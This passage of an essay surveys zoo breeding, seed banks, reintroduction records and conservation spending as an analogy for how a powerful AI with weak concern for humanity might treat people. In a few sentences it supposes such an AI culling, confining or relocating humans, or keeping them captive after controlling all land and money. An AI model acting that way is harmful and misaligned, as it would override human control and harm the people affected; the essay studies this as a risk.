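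The public has reacted angrily to some of the killings. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy two-year-old giraffe, which set off an international debate about surplus animals, according to a University of Zurich statement on ageing zoo populations. By July 2025 more than 40 baboons lived in an enclosure at Nuremberg's zoo meant for 25 and their young, and the zoo killed twelve healthy ones for lack of space, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026). A year later, hundreds of criminal complaints were still open, and *Getötete Paviane im Nürnberger Tiergarten* reports that even the zoo hoped the case would come to trial.

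Zoos do all this because they aim to preserve the population. The fewer relatives an animal has, the more valuable it is to the programme. A healthy young male with a dozen brothers can be worth less than the space he occupies, while an ageing female with no descendants may be worth flying across a continent. Leus and colleagues describe a strategy that takes this further, in which managers split a population into isolated groups and let each one inbreed. Every group loses genetic variety, but chance preserves different variants in different groups, so the population can remain diverse while its members suffer the effects of inbreeding.

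Critics in *Individuals Matter* object to captive breeding because it disregards the rights of individual animals, above all to bodily integrity. The complaints in Nuremberg suggest that part of the public agrees, at least about monkeys. Meireles and colleagues say that in their experience nobody disputes the culling of fish, amphibians and reptiles. So people can hold two standards for what counts as looking after a species, and apply one or the other depending on the animal. An AI that wanted humanity to continue might likewise be concerned with the population rather than with each person. Good studbook management could then include contraception, forced moves and killing, without any hostility towards people.

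### What zoos hold

The best global count, now old, comes from *Zoos through the Lens of the IUCN Red List* (Conde, Colchero and colleagues, 2013), which used records that 837 zoos and aquariums shared in 2011. The collections included 3,955 species of land vertebrate, of which 691, or 17%, were threatened. Those 691 were about one in seven of the world's threatened land vertebrate species.

| Class | Threatened species worldwide | Threatened species in zoos | With more than 50 animals | With more than 250 animals |
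|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 1,140 | 262 (23%) | 124 | 47 |
| Birds | 1,253 | 195 (16%) | 85 | 18 |
| Reptiles (incomplete assessment) | 802 | 178 (22%) | 77 | 20 |
| Amphibians | 1,917 | 56 (3%) | 15 | 8 |

More than half of the threatened species in these zoos numbered 50 animals or fewer across all participating zoos worldwide. Conde and colleagues also tested whether zoos had favoured threatened species, by comparing the species zoos held in each of 59 taxonomic orders with a random draw from the same order. Zoos held more threatened species than expected by chance in only two orders, turtles and a group of carnivorous Australian marsupials. They held fewer than expected among rodents, insectivores, salamanders and nine orders of birds.

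More recently, *Taking stock* (Lennon, Pernetta and colleagues, 2026) reports 106,240 vertebrates of 2,629 species in 113 zoos and aquariums in the United Kingdom. Threatened species made up 31% of the mammal species, 30% of the reptiles, 27% of the amphibians, 17% of the birds and 12% of the fish. The mean was 40 animals per species, but one species had 8,827, and the median reptile species had four. Four reptiles are enough for an exhibit, but they can help conserve their species only if zoos in other countries hold many more and all the zoos manage them as one population.

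Zoos do cooperate in this way. In July 2025, more than 350 European zoos and aquariums ran over 500 joint programmes for more than 600 species and subspecies, according to van Oosterhout and colleagues. But many joint populations are small too. Of the mammal populations that Meireles and colleagues studied, 79% in North America and 63% in Europe had fewer than 150 living animals in 2023. They excluded any population with fewer than 150 individuals on record since 1970. At the ratio of 0.3 used above, 150 animals have an effective size of 45, which is slightly too small to meet the 90% rule for a species with a ten-year generation and far too small for species with shorter generations.

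Lacy (2013), in *Achieving True Sustainability of Zoo Populations*, reported that analyses projected most breeding programmes to fall short of their stated goals. In projections for 137 North American programmes, if managers changed nothing and exchanged no animals with the outside, 64% of the populations would shrink within 25 years, and only 18% would keep 90% of their founders' gene diversity for a century. More breeding, more space and newly imported animals would raise that last share to 49%.

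Zoo populations appear to have done better so far than projected. Che-Castaldo, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *Expected demographic and genetic declines not found in most zoo and aquarium populations*, tracked more than 400 populations over nearly 20 years and found that most did not show the expected declines. This is a good reason to doubt that zoo populations are about to collapse. It is weaker evidence about the genetic goal, because 20 years is only two generations for many large animals, and the simulations by van Oosterhout and colleagues suggest that the damage takes about three generations to show.

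These shortfalls complicate the claim that people settle for the cheapest sufficient option. Zoos have a published standard for what is sufficient, and most of their populations do not meet it. Managers want more than fifty animals, but they divide a fixed amount of space among too many species. In terms of the earlier example of the three donors, the shortfalls come more from the limit on what people will pay than from a low standard for what they accept. The result for the animals is the same or worse, since a group below the standard may not last.

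### Visitors and the choice of animals

Zoos are a less direct record of concern for species than seed banks. Lennon and colleagues name visitors' spending as the main revenue of most zoos and suggest that it steers collections towards large animals that the public likes. A zoo has a reason to house a popular species whether or not the species needs help. More than four fifths of the land vertebrate species in the global count were not threatened, and their enclosures are evidence of what people will pay to see. An AI with a weak preference that humans continue would have no ticket income to cover their upkeep, and it would lack the visitors' reason for keeping them unless it also wanted to watch them.

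Zoos keep many threatened animals only because visitors pay to see them, so zoo populations may overstate how much people would do for a species out of mild concern alone. They may also understate it, because common animals that draw crowds take up space that could go to rare ones that don't.

*Advancing evidence-informed practice in modern zoos*, a 2026 review, reports that 75% of 103 European breeding programmes list insurance against extinction among their roles, and only 28% list releasing animals. Zoos keep an insurance population in case it is needed, and it may stay in captivity if it never is. Its keepers would probably deny that captivity is enough, but in practice a reserve with no planned release is hard to distinguish from a permanent collection.

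Some people will keep a species going for its own sake if it costs little, and the clearest evidence comes from animals that few people would buy a ticket to see. Among the species in British zoos and aquariums that are Extinct in the Wild, Lennon and colleagues list three small pupfish, a platyfish and a splitfin called the golden skiffia, with 1,547 fish across the five species. Keeping them probably costs little, since they live in tanks. They do not show that anyone preferred keeping the fish in tanks to protecting them in the wild, because no wild populations were left by the time of the count.

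## How often captive species return to the wild

The golden skiffia, one of the fish in those British aquariums, is in the Red List category Extinct in the Wild, which covers species that survive only in captivity, in cultivation or as populations well outside their former range. Keepers tend to see such colonies as temporary, lasting until somebody can return the animals to the wild. Whether they are right matters for the comparison with AI, because a few decades of confinement followed by release would be a very different fate for humans from permanent captivity.

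### Ninety-five species since 1950

In *Extinct in the Wild*, Smith, Abeli and colleagues (2023) searched for every species that had existed only in zoos, aquariums, botanic gardens or seed banks at some time since 1950, and found 95.

| Situation in 2022 | Species | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Still dependent on human care | 72 | Spix's macaw, Socorro dove |
| Wild again | 12 | European bison, California condor |
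| Extinct | 11 | Pinta giant tortoise, St Helena olive |

A species that left this state was therefore almost as likely to die out as to return. A well-run colony has better odds than that, because three of the extinct species never had a captive breeding group. The last Pinta giant tortoise, a male named Lonesome George, lived in captivity for 40 years. Rescuers caught only three Christmas Island skinks of one species, all female. They caught only one po'ouli, a Hawaiian bird, and it died after 78 days. Other colonies did breed and still failed. Disease killed the last snails of one freshwater species in 2011, 18 years after biologists collected the species before a reservoir was filled. Several institutions held the last Catarina pupfish, and probably none of them realized how serious the overall decline was before the final fish died in 2014.

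Some of the 72 species still in human care are nearly re-established in the wild. China has more than 9,000 milu, or Père David's deer, across the species' native range. *Reestablishment and Conservation Implications of the Milu Deer Population in Poyang Lake* counts this among the most successful reintroductions in the world, yet the Red List still lists the deer as Extinct in the Wild. But no one has ever tried to return 41 of the 72 species. One is the Socorro dove, from an island off Mexico, whose captive line began with 17 birds that collectors took to a Californian bird-keeper in 1925 and has now lasted about 37 generations. People had tried to return 60% of the animals that Smith and colleagues studied, but only 26% of the plants.

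Many of the plants lack even the cheapest form of storage, frozen seeds. A statistical model predicted that 31 of the 35 plants tested have seeds that survive drying, but dedicated seed banks reported holding only 11 of the 39 plant species still in human care. Some gardens may also hold seeds but list them under their living collections. Still, if people reliably chose the cheapest option that satisfied them, almost all of these plants would already be stored as frozen seeds. The animals are not much more secure. Half of the species with known numbers had fewer than 500 individuals, and most lived at four institutions or fewer.

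The number of species listed as Extinct in the Wild on the Red List rose from 84 in 2022 (40 animals and 44 plants) to 87 in the second update of 2025 (41 animals and 46 plants).

### What counts as a success

Success rates for individual projects look poor. *Leadership and management influences the outcome of wildlife reintroduction programs* notes that repeated audits have found reintroductions unlikely to succeed, and reviews have generally put the success rate below 20%.

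Such figures depend heavily on how success is defined. The aim is a population that persists without help, but confirming that would take too long, so reviewers use substitutes. According to *How to plan reintroductions of long-lived birds*, one proposal counts a project as successful once the first wild-born generation breeds. Another requires three years of breeding in which the young joining the population outnumber the adults that die. Guam rails, which are flightless birds, have bred on the island of Rota after being released there, but managers have had to keep adding birds to maintain the population. A reviewer could record Rota as a success or a failure, depending on the definition.

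Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026) counted species instead of projects in *Inevitable fates?* and reported a much more favourable figure. They studied 141 bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 wild individuals at some time since 1950, and called a species recovered if it later reached at least 100.

| What conservationists did | Species | Reached 100 | Died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted directly, by tackling a threat or managing the animals | 51 | 31 (61%) | 6 (12%) |
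| Passed laws, ran campaigns or did nothing | 90 | 2 (2%) | 33 (37%) |

Seven of the recovered species had no wild individuals at all at their lowest point.

A rate below 20% and a rate of 61% can both be right, because a species can have several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts would give a species a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). The threshold of 100 animals is also low, and about a third of the 51 species never had a captive programme.

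But attempts are not independent when the same threat kills every group that people release. In the 2026 model, a species had more than a 70% chance of reaching 100 if people both reduced the threats to it and managed its population, for example by captive breeding. With neither, the chance was about 5%. Each measure alone was also associated with better odds, but the estimates are too uncertain to rank the two. They also don't prove that the help caused the recoveries, since conservationists may have chosen the easier cases. Smith and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that particular kinds of threat had attracted or deterred help, but they still consider some bias plausible.

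### Condor, horse and macaw

Releasing captive-bred birds helped the peregrine falcon recover in the United States after the country removed the main threat by banning DDT, a pesticide that made the falcons' eggshells too thin. The number of breeding pairs there rose from about 40 in 1975 to more than 1,600 by 1999, according to *An updated review of fish species reintroductions*.

California condors were poisoned too, by the lead that hunters' ammunition leaves in the carcasses they eat. People also persecuted them. Biologists had caught the last known wild birds by 1987 and built a captive population from 22 birds, 14 of which became founders. They began releases in 1992, recaptured every released condor in 1994 because of behavioural problems, and started again in 1995. In the early 1990s the programme cost about US$1 million a year. Condors now breed in the wild again, but the Red List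 still rated them Critically Endangered in 2020. They have enough land, but carcasses still contain lead, so field teams continue to trap condors to test their blood and treat the poisoned ones.

Zoos were part of the original threat to Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of the Central Asian steppe. *An Update on Status and Conservation of the Przewalski's Horse* names Western demand for captive animals as an important cause of its disappearance from the wild, where it was last seen in 1969. After the Second World War only 31 horses remained in captivity, and only nine could breed. From the 1970s zoos exchanged horses to limit inbreeding, and by the 1990s the studbook had recorded more than 1,500. Releases in Mongolia began that decade. By then zoos bred their own foals and had no reason to catch wild ones, and Mongolia still had open steppe, some of it protected. The Red List moved the species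 from Extinct in the Wild to Critically Endangered in 2008 and to Endangered in 2011.

Spix's macaw, a blue parrot from north-eastern Brazil, has done well in captivity but badly after release. Its captive population began with 17 birds, only seven of which became founders. *Nació en un zoológico de Brasil el primer polluelo de guacamayo* (Costas, 2026) puts the world total at about 330 and reports the first chick to hatch in a Brazilian zoo. Releases began in 2022, and *Liberaron 20 ejemplares de esta especie para devolverla a la naturaleza* (Araya) reports that the programme released 20 birds and lost 11. In 2025 an outbreak of beak and feather disease, an incurable viral infection that can kill parrots, reached the released birds, and macaws were quarantined in the city of Petrolina. *Brazil's Beautiful Blue Bird Was the Star of the Animated Hit 'Rio'* (Hammer, 2026) describes an effort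 that collapsed in controversy and confusion. Trapping and the loss of woodland had already driven the macaw out of the wild. The virus added another threat, and it spreads easily among parrots kept together, so a programme can fully restore the habitat and still fail because its birds carry disease.

When a species has lost its habitat, captivity can help it return to the wild only if somebody restores that habitat. Rescuers took 150 Yarkon bream, an Israeli fish, into captivity in 1999, days before drought dried out the species' last streams. They began returning the fish three years later, alongside work on the habitat, and the wild population is growing. Parreys' thermal snail lived in a single warm lake in Romania, which dried up almost completely in 2014 because people had pumped out too much groundwater, leaving captive snails no lake to return to. Attempts to breed them failed, and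 the last one died in 2016 (Fräßdorf, 2026, *IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*).

When managers cannot remove a threat, they sometimes move the species away from it. Brown tree snakes wiped out the Guam rail on Guam, and a release there into an area cleared of snakes failed after a typhoon destroyed the snake barrier in 2002. The rails on the small island of Cocos now sustain themselves, which is why the species was moved out of the Red List's Extinct in the Wild category in 2019.

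### What captivity changes

The animals that go back also differ from the ones that people took in. Captivity kills few animals through hunger or predators, and it favours those that stay calm near people and breed in small enclosures. If such traits are partly genetic, they become more common with each generation. Breeders estimate the change with a simple equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

Here *S* is the difference between the animals that breed and the population as a whole, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change per generation. Suppose Ansel frogs in the zoo colony leap away when a hand comes within 40 cm on average, but nervous frogs feed badly, so the frogs that breed average 35 cm. If *h*² is 0.3, the distance shrinks by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 cm per generation. If selection stayed that strong, the distance would fall to 10 cm after 20 generations,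 or 60 years. These frogs would be easy for keepers to look after, but also easy for herons to catch.

Geneticists have measured the effect in steelhead trout, which hatcheries breed and release into rivers. In the Hood River in Oregon, researchers used DNA to match returning adults to their parents and count each parent's surviving offspring. Hatchery fish left fewer than wild fish. The parents that did best in the hatchery tended to have the offspring that did worst in the wild, which suggests adaptation to the hatchery and not simply inbreeding or poor care.

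Smith and colleagues, drawing on a 2008 review by the geneticist Richard Frankham, note that the risk of adapting to captivity rises with population size and genetic diversity, because selection has more variants to work on. The large, varied colony that the 90% rule calls for is therefore the most at risk of adapting to captivity. Stored seeds avoid this problem because they don't reproduce in the freezer. But their habitat keeps changing while they are stored, so they may be poorly adapted to the place where people sow them.

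A captive line can lose learned behavior as well as genes. Young condors normally spend a long time with adults, and the first ones released in California had no experienced wild birds to follow. There is more direct evidence from the regent honeyeater, a rare Australian songbird whose young males learn their song from older males. Ross Crates and colleagues (2021) compared old and new recordings with breeding records and found that where honeyeaters had become very scarce, some males sang only the songs of other species. Males with unusual songs were less likely to find a mate or to nest. The captive-bred birds sang differently from all the wild ones. A zoo can try to teach a lost song from recordings, but only if someone recorded it while wild males still sang it.

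Longer captivity is therefore riskier, and returning a species to the wild afterwards is more expensive. Keepers may have to train animals before release, or select against traits that they accidentally favoured for decades.

### Who pays for the return

Spending usually continues after release. Moving grey wolves back into parts of North America cost US$6.7 million over eight years, even without captive breeding. In the 2026 study, species that recovered after direct help took a median of 18 years from the first action to reach a population of 100. At the condor's early yearly cost, 18 years would come to US$18 million. Some species also face threats that never go away. Australia's numbat, a small marsupial, has recovered from about 300 animals in the late 1970s to between 2,000 and 3,000, thanks to predator control, fenced reserves and breeding at Perth Zoo. Fräßdorf warns that it could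 quickly lose this progress if people stopped controlling cats and foxes.

The donor who was content with a captive colony of Ansel frogs could not afford to protect the valley and sees little extra value in doing so. Keeping the colony doesn't raise the money, however long it lasts, so the frogs stay in their tanks unless someone else values wild frogs enough to pay the difference.

The people who paid to return captive animals to the wild were often not the ones who first took them in. Collectors wanted Przewalski's horses for display, and the people who later paid to release them in Mongolia had other aims. Captivity was still a real benefit, because the horse would be extinct without it. Nobody has yet tried to return the Socorro dove to the wild, a century after the first birds arrived in California. If an AI controlled all the land and money, there might be nobody else who could pay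 for a release, and the people it kept would then stay where they were unless the AI itself came to want more for them.

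## Where conservation money and land go

Governments control most of the money that could pay for a species' return, and most of the legal power to close land to miners and farmers. They appear to spend far more on habitat than anyone spends on seed banks, frozen zoos and captive breeding. They have also protected more than a sixth of the world's land, though much of it is land that few people wanted for anything else. If people settled for zoo colonies and stored seeds wherever habitat costs more, as step 4 of the argument assumes, we would expect governments to favour storage and captive breeding in their budgets and to protect little land.

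### Budgets for habitat and for storage

The broadest estimate of this money, from the United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, is that "nature-based solutions" received US$220 billion in 2023, about 90% of it from governments. Much of this has little to do with saving species, since it includes about $66 billion for farming, forestry and fishing and another $15 billion for wastewater. The item closest to habitat protection is the $82.2 billion that governments spent domestically on biodiversity and landscapes, 11% more than in 2022.

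Even that item covers more than protected areas. It also includes work on threatened species, reintroductions, scenery and the repair of old mines and quarries, so a little of it may pay for captive breeding. UNEP's analysts estimated it indirectly, multiplying each national budget line by a fixed fraction, the same in every country, to get the part that counts as nature-based.

The storage costs from earlier sections look tiny beside it:

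| Spending | Amount a year | What the figure leaves out or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes, 2023 | US$82.2 billion | Leaves out private money and foreign aid; mixes in scenery and mine repair |
| Svalbard seed vault, running costs | about €1 million | The genebanks that collect, test and regrow the seeds |
| German grant for the northern white rhino, average over six years | about €1 million | Other donors' money |
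| California condor programme, early 1990s | about US$1 million | Three decades of inflation and later field work |
| Average captive breeding programme in Australia | A$200,000 | Iconic species, which cost up to A$1.2 million |

The last four rows describe single programmes, so their sum isn't a world total. More than 130 genebanks keep spare seeds at Svalbard, and each would have to spend about $630 million a year for storage to match the $82.2 billion for habitat. If the world had 2,000 such banks (an invented number), each would still have to spend $41 million a year.

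The cost of zoo breeding can be estimated in a similar way. The 2011 global count found 691 threatened species of land vertebrate in zoos. If each cost as much as Australia's most expensive programmes, the total would be about A$830 million, less than 1% of the governments' figure. If each had a colony as costly as the large all-live one in the Oregon spotted frog model, at more than CAD$5 million a year, the total would be about CAD$3.5 billion. These estimates leave out fish, invertebrates and the extra cost when several regions breed the same species separately. They also leave out zoos' spending on field projects, which counts as habitat spending. Large errors would not change the conclusion. Even if only a tenth of the $82.2 billion went to parks and reserves, spending on habitat would be well above either zoo estimate.

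Habitat can take most of the money even when few species get it, though, because it is expensive. Suppose that banking a plant species costs 1 unit a year and protecting its habitat costs 100, as in the most favourable estimate for seeds. A government that banks 90 species and protects habitat for another 10 spends 90 units on storage and 1,000 on habitat. Habitat gets 92% of the money, but 90 of the 100 species exist only in a freezer. So we can tell from the budget figures that societies still pay for habitat, but not how many species get it.

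People also pay to protect habitat for reasons other than the species in it. Forests reduce flooding, parks attract tourists, and the budget line includes landscapes that people find beautiful. Some of the $82.2 billion is therefore no better evidence of mild concern for wildlife than spending on zoo tickets is.

### What the other side of the ledger shows

UNEP compares its figure of $220 billion with the $7.3 trillion that went to activities that damage nature in the same year, more than 30 times as much. Government subsidies make up $2.4 trillion of this, including $1.13 trillion for fossil fuels and about $0.4 trillion each for farming and water use. The other $4.9 trillion is private loans, bonds and share purchases.

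The private figure depends heavily on a scoring rule. Analysts started with ratings of how severely each industry affects nature in 13 ways, such as land use or toxic pollution. If an industry had one "very high" rating or at least five "high" ones, they counted 90% of its finance as harmful. They counted 60% for two to four "high" ratings and 30% for one. UNEP admits that these thresholds have no empirical basis, and its analysts adjusted them to give a total close to the previous edition's. The ratings also don't account for what a particular company does to limit its damage. Comparing only public money avoids this problem and gives a ratio of about 12 to 1, with $2.4 trillion in harmful subsidies against $197 billion for nature-based solutions.

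Few of these payments are meant to harm wildlife. Governments subsidise diesel because voters and fishing fleets want it cheap, and fish suffer as a side effect. Many writers on AI risk expect humans to suffer in the same way.

The figures also give a rough measure of how much people care. UNEP says nature-based solutions will need $571 billion a year by 2030, which it equates with 0.5% of world output. By that equation, $82.2 billion is around 0.07% of world output, or ten dollars a year per person. That is certainly a weak preference, but the money still buys habitat.

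### How the Convention ranks the two

Governments have also agreed that conservation in the wild should come first. Article 8 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country except the United States has joined, covers this in situ conservation. It commits members to set up a system of protected areas, restore damaged ecosystems, control invasive species and help threatened ones recover. Under Article 9, members should pursue ex situ conservation "predominantly for the purpose of complementing in-situ measures". They should also work towards returning threatened species to their natural habitats, and regulate collecting so that filling a zoo or seed bank does not endanger the wild population.

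By the treaty's ranking, a government that kept the Ansel frog only as frozen cells, when it could have protected the valley, would have its priorities backwards. But accepting that ranking commits members to little, because both articles bind them only "as far as possible and as appropriate". In 2022 members set a more demanding target, to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030.

They are well short of it. Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*, the online version of the global database, gives these shares for August 2026:

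| | Protected areas | With other conserved areas |
|---|---|---|
| Land and inland waters | 17.36% | 18.45% |
| Sea | 9.81% | 10.03% |

The last column adds places that people manage for another purpose but in ways that also conserve wildlife, such as some military land and sacred sites.

Officially protected areas can also get little protection in practice. According to the 2024 Protected Planet report, only 5.7% of the ocean lay in protected areas that were operating under a plan or actively managed, and only 8.52% of land was both protected and connected to other protected land. Most recent progress in protecting the ocean has been in countries' own waters. According to IUCN, 1.66% of the high seas, which make up over 60% of the ocean's surface, is protected. The first treaty devoted to wildlife there came into force only in January 2026.

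A lack of money is one obstacle to the 30% target. A study reported by HAC for Nature and People, a coalition of governments that supports the target, found that international funding for it was $4 billion a year short. Governments spend about 600 times that amount on subsidies that harm nature.

Still, people have set aside an area nearly a fifth the size of the world's land, far more than they would if they were content to keep species only as stored seeds and captive animals. How generous this was depends on what they gave up to protect it.

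### High, steep and far from roads

Conservationists have long complained that parks consist of "rock and ice". Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, tested the complaint in the 147 countries that protected at least 100 square kilometres. They divided each country into squares of one square kilometre and recorded each square's slope, elevation, distance from roads and cities, suitability for farming and number of species. Then they fitted a model of the form

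*P*(protected) = Φ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × slope + *b*₂ × elevation + …),

where Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the *b*s are weights that the model estimates separately for each country. If a country had scattered its reserves at random, or had chosen land typical of the country as a whole, slope and the other features would not help to predict which squares it protected. In most countries they did.

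| Feature | Countries where protection favoured | Countries where it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | steeper land: 107 | flatter land: 25 |
| Elevation | higher land: 88 | lower land: 52 |
| Roads | land farther away: 108 | land nearer: 26 |
| Cities | land farther away: 107 | land nearer: 33 |
| Farming | poorer land: 76 | better land: 56 |
| Species | fewer species: 80 | more species: 50 |

The table leaves out countries where a feature made no statistically clear difference. The split for farming could be due to chance, but the other splits are too lopsided to be.

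Joppa and Pfaff measured the overall bias by using the model to calculate how likely each square was to be protected, given its features. The average probability was 24% for protected squares and 8% for unprotected ones. In the median country, the probability was three times as high for protected squares as for the rest, whereas random siting would give a ratio of about 1. The strictest reserves were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than other reserves, though the median ratio for that comparison was only 1.3.

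The bias did not appear to depend on the size of a country's economy. This check was only exploratory, but it gives little support to the hope that countries give up valuable land once they can afford to. Some protected areas within countries are exceptions. In the United States, for example, the National Wildlife Refuge System targets breeding birds and lies mostly on lower, more fertile land, although the country's protected land as a whole shows the usual bias.

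Newer work suggests that governments still tend to protect land that is poor for farming. In *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations*, Venter, Magrach and colleagues compared protected areas from before 2004 with those that governments added between 2004 and 2014. Both groups appeared to lie away from good farmland, and neither was concentrated where threatened vertebrates live.

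*Global prioritization schemes vary in their impact* (Tjaden-McClement, Naidoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scientific advice could change the pattern. The study used two well-known maps of places conservationists wanted to protect. Biodiversity Hotspots, from 2000, marks regions that have many plants found nowhere else and have lost more than 70% of their habitat. Last of the Wild, from 2002, marks the least disturbed places in each type of habitat. The team paired squares of land inside the marked areas with squares outside them in the same country and type of habitat, with similar elevation, farming potential, roads and population. They then compared how fast protection grew in the two groups before and after each map's publication.

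The hotspots map made no detectable difference to protection. The protected share of its squares rose from 5.3% in 1980 to 12.1% in 2021, while the share in matching squares rose from 4.4% to 11.3%. After the wilderness map appeared, protection grew 0.14 percentage points a year faster in its squares than in matching ones. Over 19 years this added about 322,000 square kilometres of protected land, slightly more than the area of Poland. Governments followed the advice for places they could protect at little cost. The hotspots result is less certain because the team found no suitable match for 86% of the hotspot squares and had to drop them.

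### Sparing what nobody wants

Protecting remote mountains is a second cheap way to satisfy a weak preference. Freezing the Ansel frog's cells saves money by keeping less of the frog, whereas protecting land keeps wild animals, streams and predators intact and saves money when nobody wanted to build or farm there. Which species benefit then depends on where they live. A frog on a bare summit may be protected by a national park, while the Ansel frog, whose valley contains something a mining company wants, may be kept only as frozen cells or not at all.

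Protecting cheap land is not always a cheap way to save species, because the land may be in little danger. Suppose a remote valley costs $50,000 a year to protect, and without protection there is a 5% chance that somebody would destroy it. The Ansel frog's valley costs $900,000 a year, and without protection there is a 90% chance that the mine would destroy it. For the price of protecting the frog's valley, a government could protect 18 remote ones. On average, that would prevent the loss of 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 valleys, the same as protecting the frog's valley, even though 18 times as many valleys would be protected.

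Governments seem to have protected far fewer threatened species than they could have for the same money. From 2004 to 2014, new protected areas brought 85 more threatened vertebrate species under protection. Venter and colleagues calculated that governments could have covered 3,086 if they had chosen the same area of land with those species in mind, or 2,553 for the same cost, which is thirty times as many as they did cover. If governments had been looking for the cheapest way to protect species, they would have chosen different land. The land they chose kept conflict with farmers low.

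*Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves* (Fleury, O'Hara and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this to conservation targets. A government that must protect a set percentage by a deadline can do so quickly by designating a few huge reserves in little-used places, such as the waters of overseas territories. Planning software often adds to the bias because it finds the cheapest way to cover a fixed share of each species' range, and so avoids busy places.

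Their model of the oceans covers 773 threatened marine species and the harm they suffer from fishing, accidental catch, shipping and habitat damage. A plan to protect 30% of each species' range at the lowest cost to fishing removed 17.3% of the total harm and cost $10.9 billion in fishing value. A second plan, designed to reduce harm, removed 19.6% with 60% less area and 40% less cost. The model assumes that fishing boats do not move elsewhere, and Fleury and colleagues doubt that governments would accept the second plan because it closes waters that industries use heavily.

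Remote reserves are still worth having. Roads and mines spread, so they may reach a forest that is safe today within twenty years, and the forest is much cheaper to protect before anyone has plans for it. Intact places also keep whole communities of species that damaged ones have lost. *Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals* (Negret, Rincon-Parra and colleagues, 2026) reports very little human pressure in protected areas, which average 1.00 on an index whose global average is 6.06. A few huge reserves probably pull that average down, because 43% of individual protected areas had high pressure on more than half of their land.

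The same team then compared protected forest in the Peruvian Amazon with unprotected forest that faced a similar risk of clearing, so that remoteness alone could not explain the difference. Between 2005 and 2021, protection prevented about half of the forest loss that would otherwise have occurred. Governments may choose land they can easily spare, but some of it would have been cleared without protection.

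### Whether a backup weakens protection

Stored cells could make people more willing to give up wild habitat, even if storing them costs almost nothing. Lean, Latham and colleagues (2025), in *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard*, call this a moral hazard, meaning that a new technology or policy weakens people's incentive to behave responsibly by making the consequences of risky behaviour seem less serious. For example, a driver with full insurance may park less carefully. In conservation, the worry used to be about zoos and seed banks, but it is now mostly about de-extinction, the use of genetic technology or breeding to re-create an extinct species or something close to it.

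The argument depends on what people believe about the backup. Suppose a project brings a benefit *B* and destroys a species worth *V* to the person deciding. Let *q* be the chance they give the backup of working, and *r* the fraction of the species' worth that they think the restored version would have. They accept the project if

*B* > *V* × (1 − *qr*).

With *B* = 60 and *V* = 100, a person who expects no restoration refuses. Someone who thinks restoration is 80% likely to work, and that the new animals would be worth 90% as much as the originals, expects to lose only 28 and accepts. A third person also gives restoration an 80% chance but considers the new animals a poor imitation, worth 30% as much as the originals. They expect to lose 76 and refuse. So a backup endangers habitat mainly when people both trust it and consider the restored animals the same species.

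Many conservationists fear this. Nautilus' *Is Talking about De-Extinction a Moral Hazard* reports that an overwhelming majority of the conservation biologists one author interviewed for a book on de-extinction shared this concern. In a 2019 survey that Lean and colleagues cite, 43% of experts had concerns about de-extinction's effect on current conservation.

There was an earlier dispute of this kind over the last wild California condors. In the mid-1980s the US Fish and Wildlife Service decided to catch every remaining bird, and the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, sued to stop it. A trial judge sided with the society, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1986 and the captures went ahead. Opponents feared, among other things, that the condors' range would be much harder to defend against development once no condors flew over it. The agency believed the birds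 were dying too fast to leave in the wild. The government had created a condor refuge on former ranch land in California in 1985, and it kept that refuge while all the condors were in zoos. But this is only one refuge, and the programme always intended to release birds, so it is weak evidence of what happens when nobody plans a return.

A more recent case involved a much weaker backup. On 7 April 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out some 10,000 years ago. It had made 20 edits to grey wolf genes. Within two days Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, whose department oversees the protection of endangered species, used the announcement to argue for weaker environmental laws. His advice was to "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal". Lean and colleagues doubt that de-extinction changed his mind, since in their view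 he had shown no interest in protecting species before. If they are right, the technology gave him an excuse, which could still do harm if it persuades other people to stop opposing weaker laws.

Lean and colleagues tested the public's reaction in an experiment with 363 people in the United States. Each read about a project that would wipe out a species. In one version, a port and highway would destroy the last breeding ponds of the dusky gopher frog. In the other, a desalination plant for an AI data centre would take the last habitat of the salt marsh harvest mouse. Half the participants read that the developers would make up for the loss by funding conservation of other threatened species. The rest read that scientists would store the animal's DNA, later put it into a related species and release the resulting animals in a new habitat. Participants then rated statements on a seven-point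 scale, and the table gives the share who agreed.

| Statement | Frog: other species protected | Frog: re-created | Mouse: other species protected | Mouse: re-created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The extinction would be bad | 77% | 69% | 77% | 75% |
| The project's benefits outweigh the extinction | 36% | 37% | 29% | 37% |
| If the remedy works, more such projects would be acceptable | 29% | 20% | 26% | 33% |

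None of these differences between the two remedies was statistically significant, and on the last statement the differences for the frog and the mouse were in opposite directions. These results are good evidence against a large effect, but a sample of this size could easily miss a shift of less than about half a point on the scale.

A bigger limitation is that nobody read about a project that offered no remedy. The experiment shows that people were no more willing to accept extinction when the project offered to store DNA than when it offered conservation elsewhere. Both offers might have made people more willing than no offer would have, and whether they did is the question that matters for a seed bank or a frozen zoo.

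Within the groups that read about stored DNA, 52% of those who thought scientists could re-create the species considered the extinction justified, compared with 17% of those who doubted it or were unsure. The inequality predicts this pattern, but it could also arise if people who already favoured the project talked themselves into believing in the remedy. If belief had converted many opponents, acceptance should have been clearly higher in these groups than in the others, unless the promise to protect other species converted just as many. It wasn't clearly higher, so the self-serving explanation looks somewhat more likely.

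Research on climate engineering, which poses a similar temptation, mostly suggests the same thing. Lean and colleagues report that hearing about technical fixes for the climate usually leaves people's support for cutting emissions unchanged or raises it. However, a 2017 study found that learning about some methods of removing carbon dioxide lowered support indirectly, by making climate change seem less threatening.

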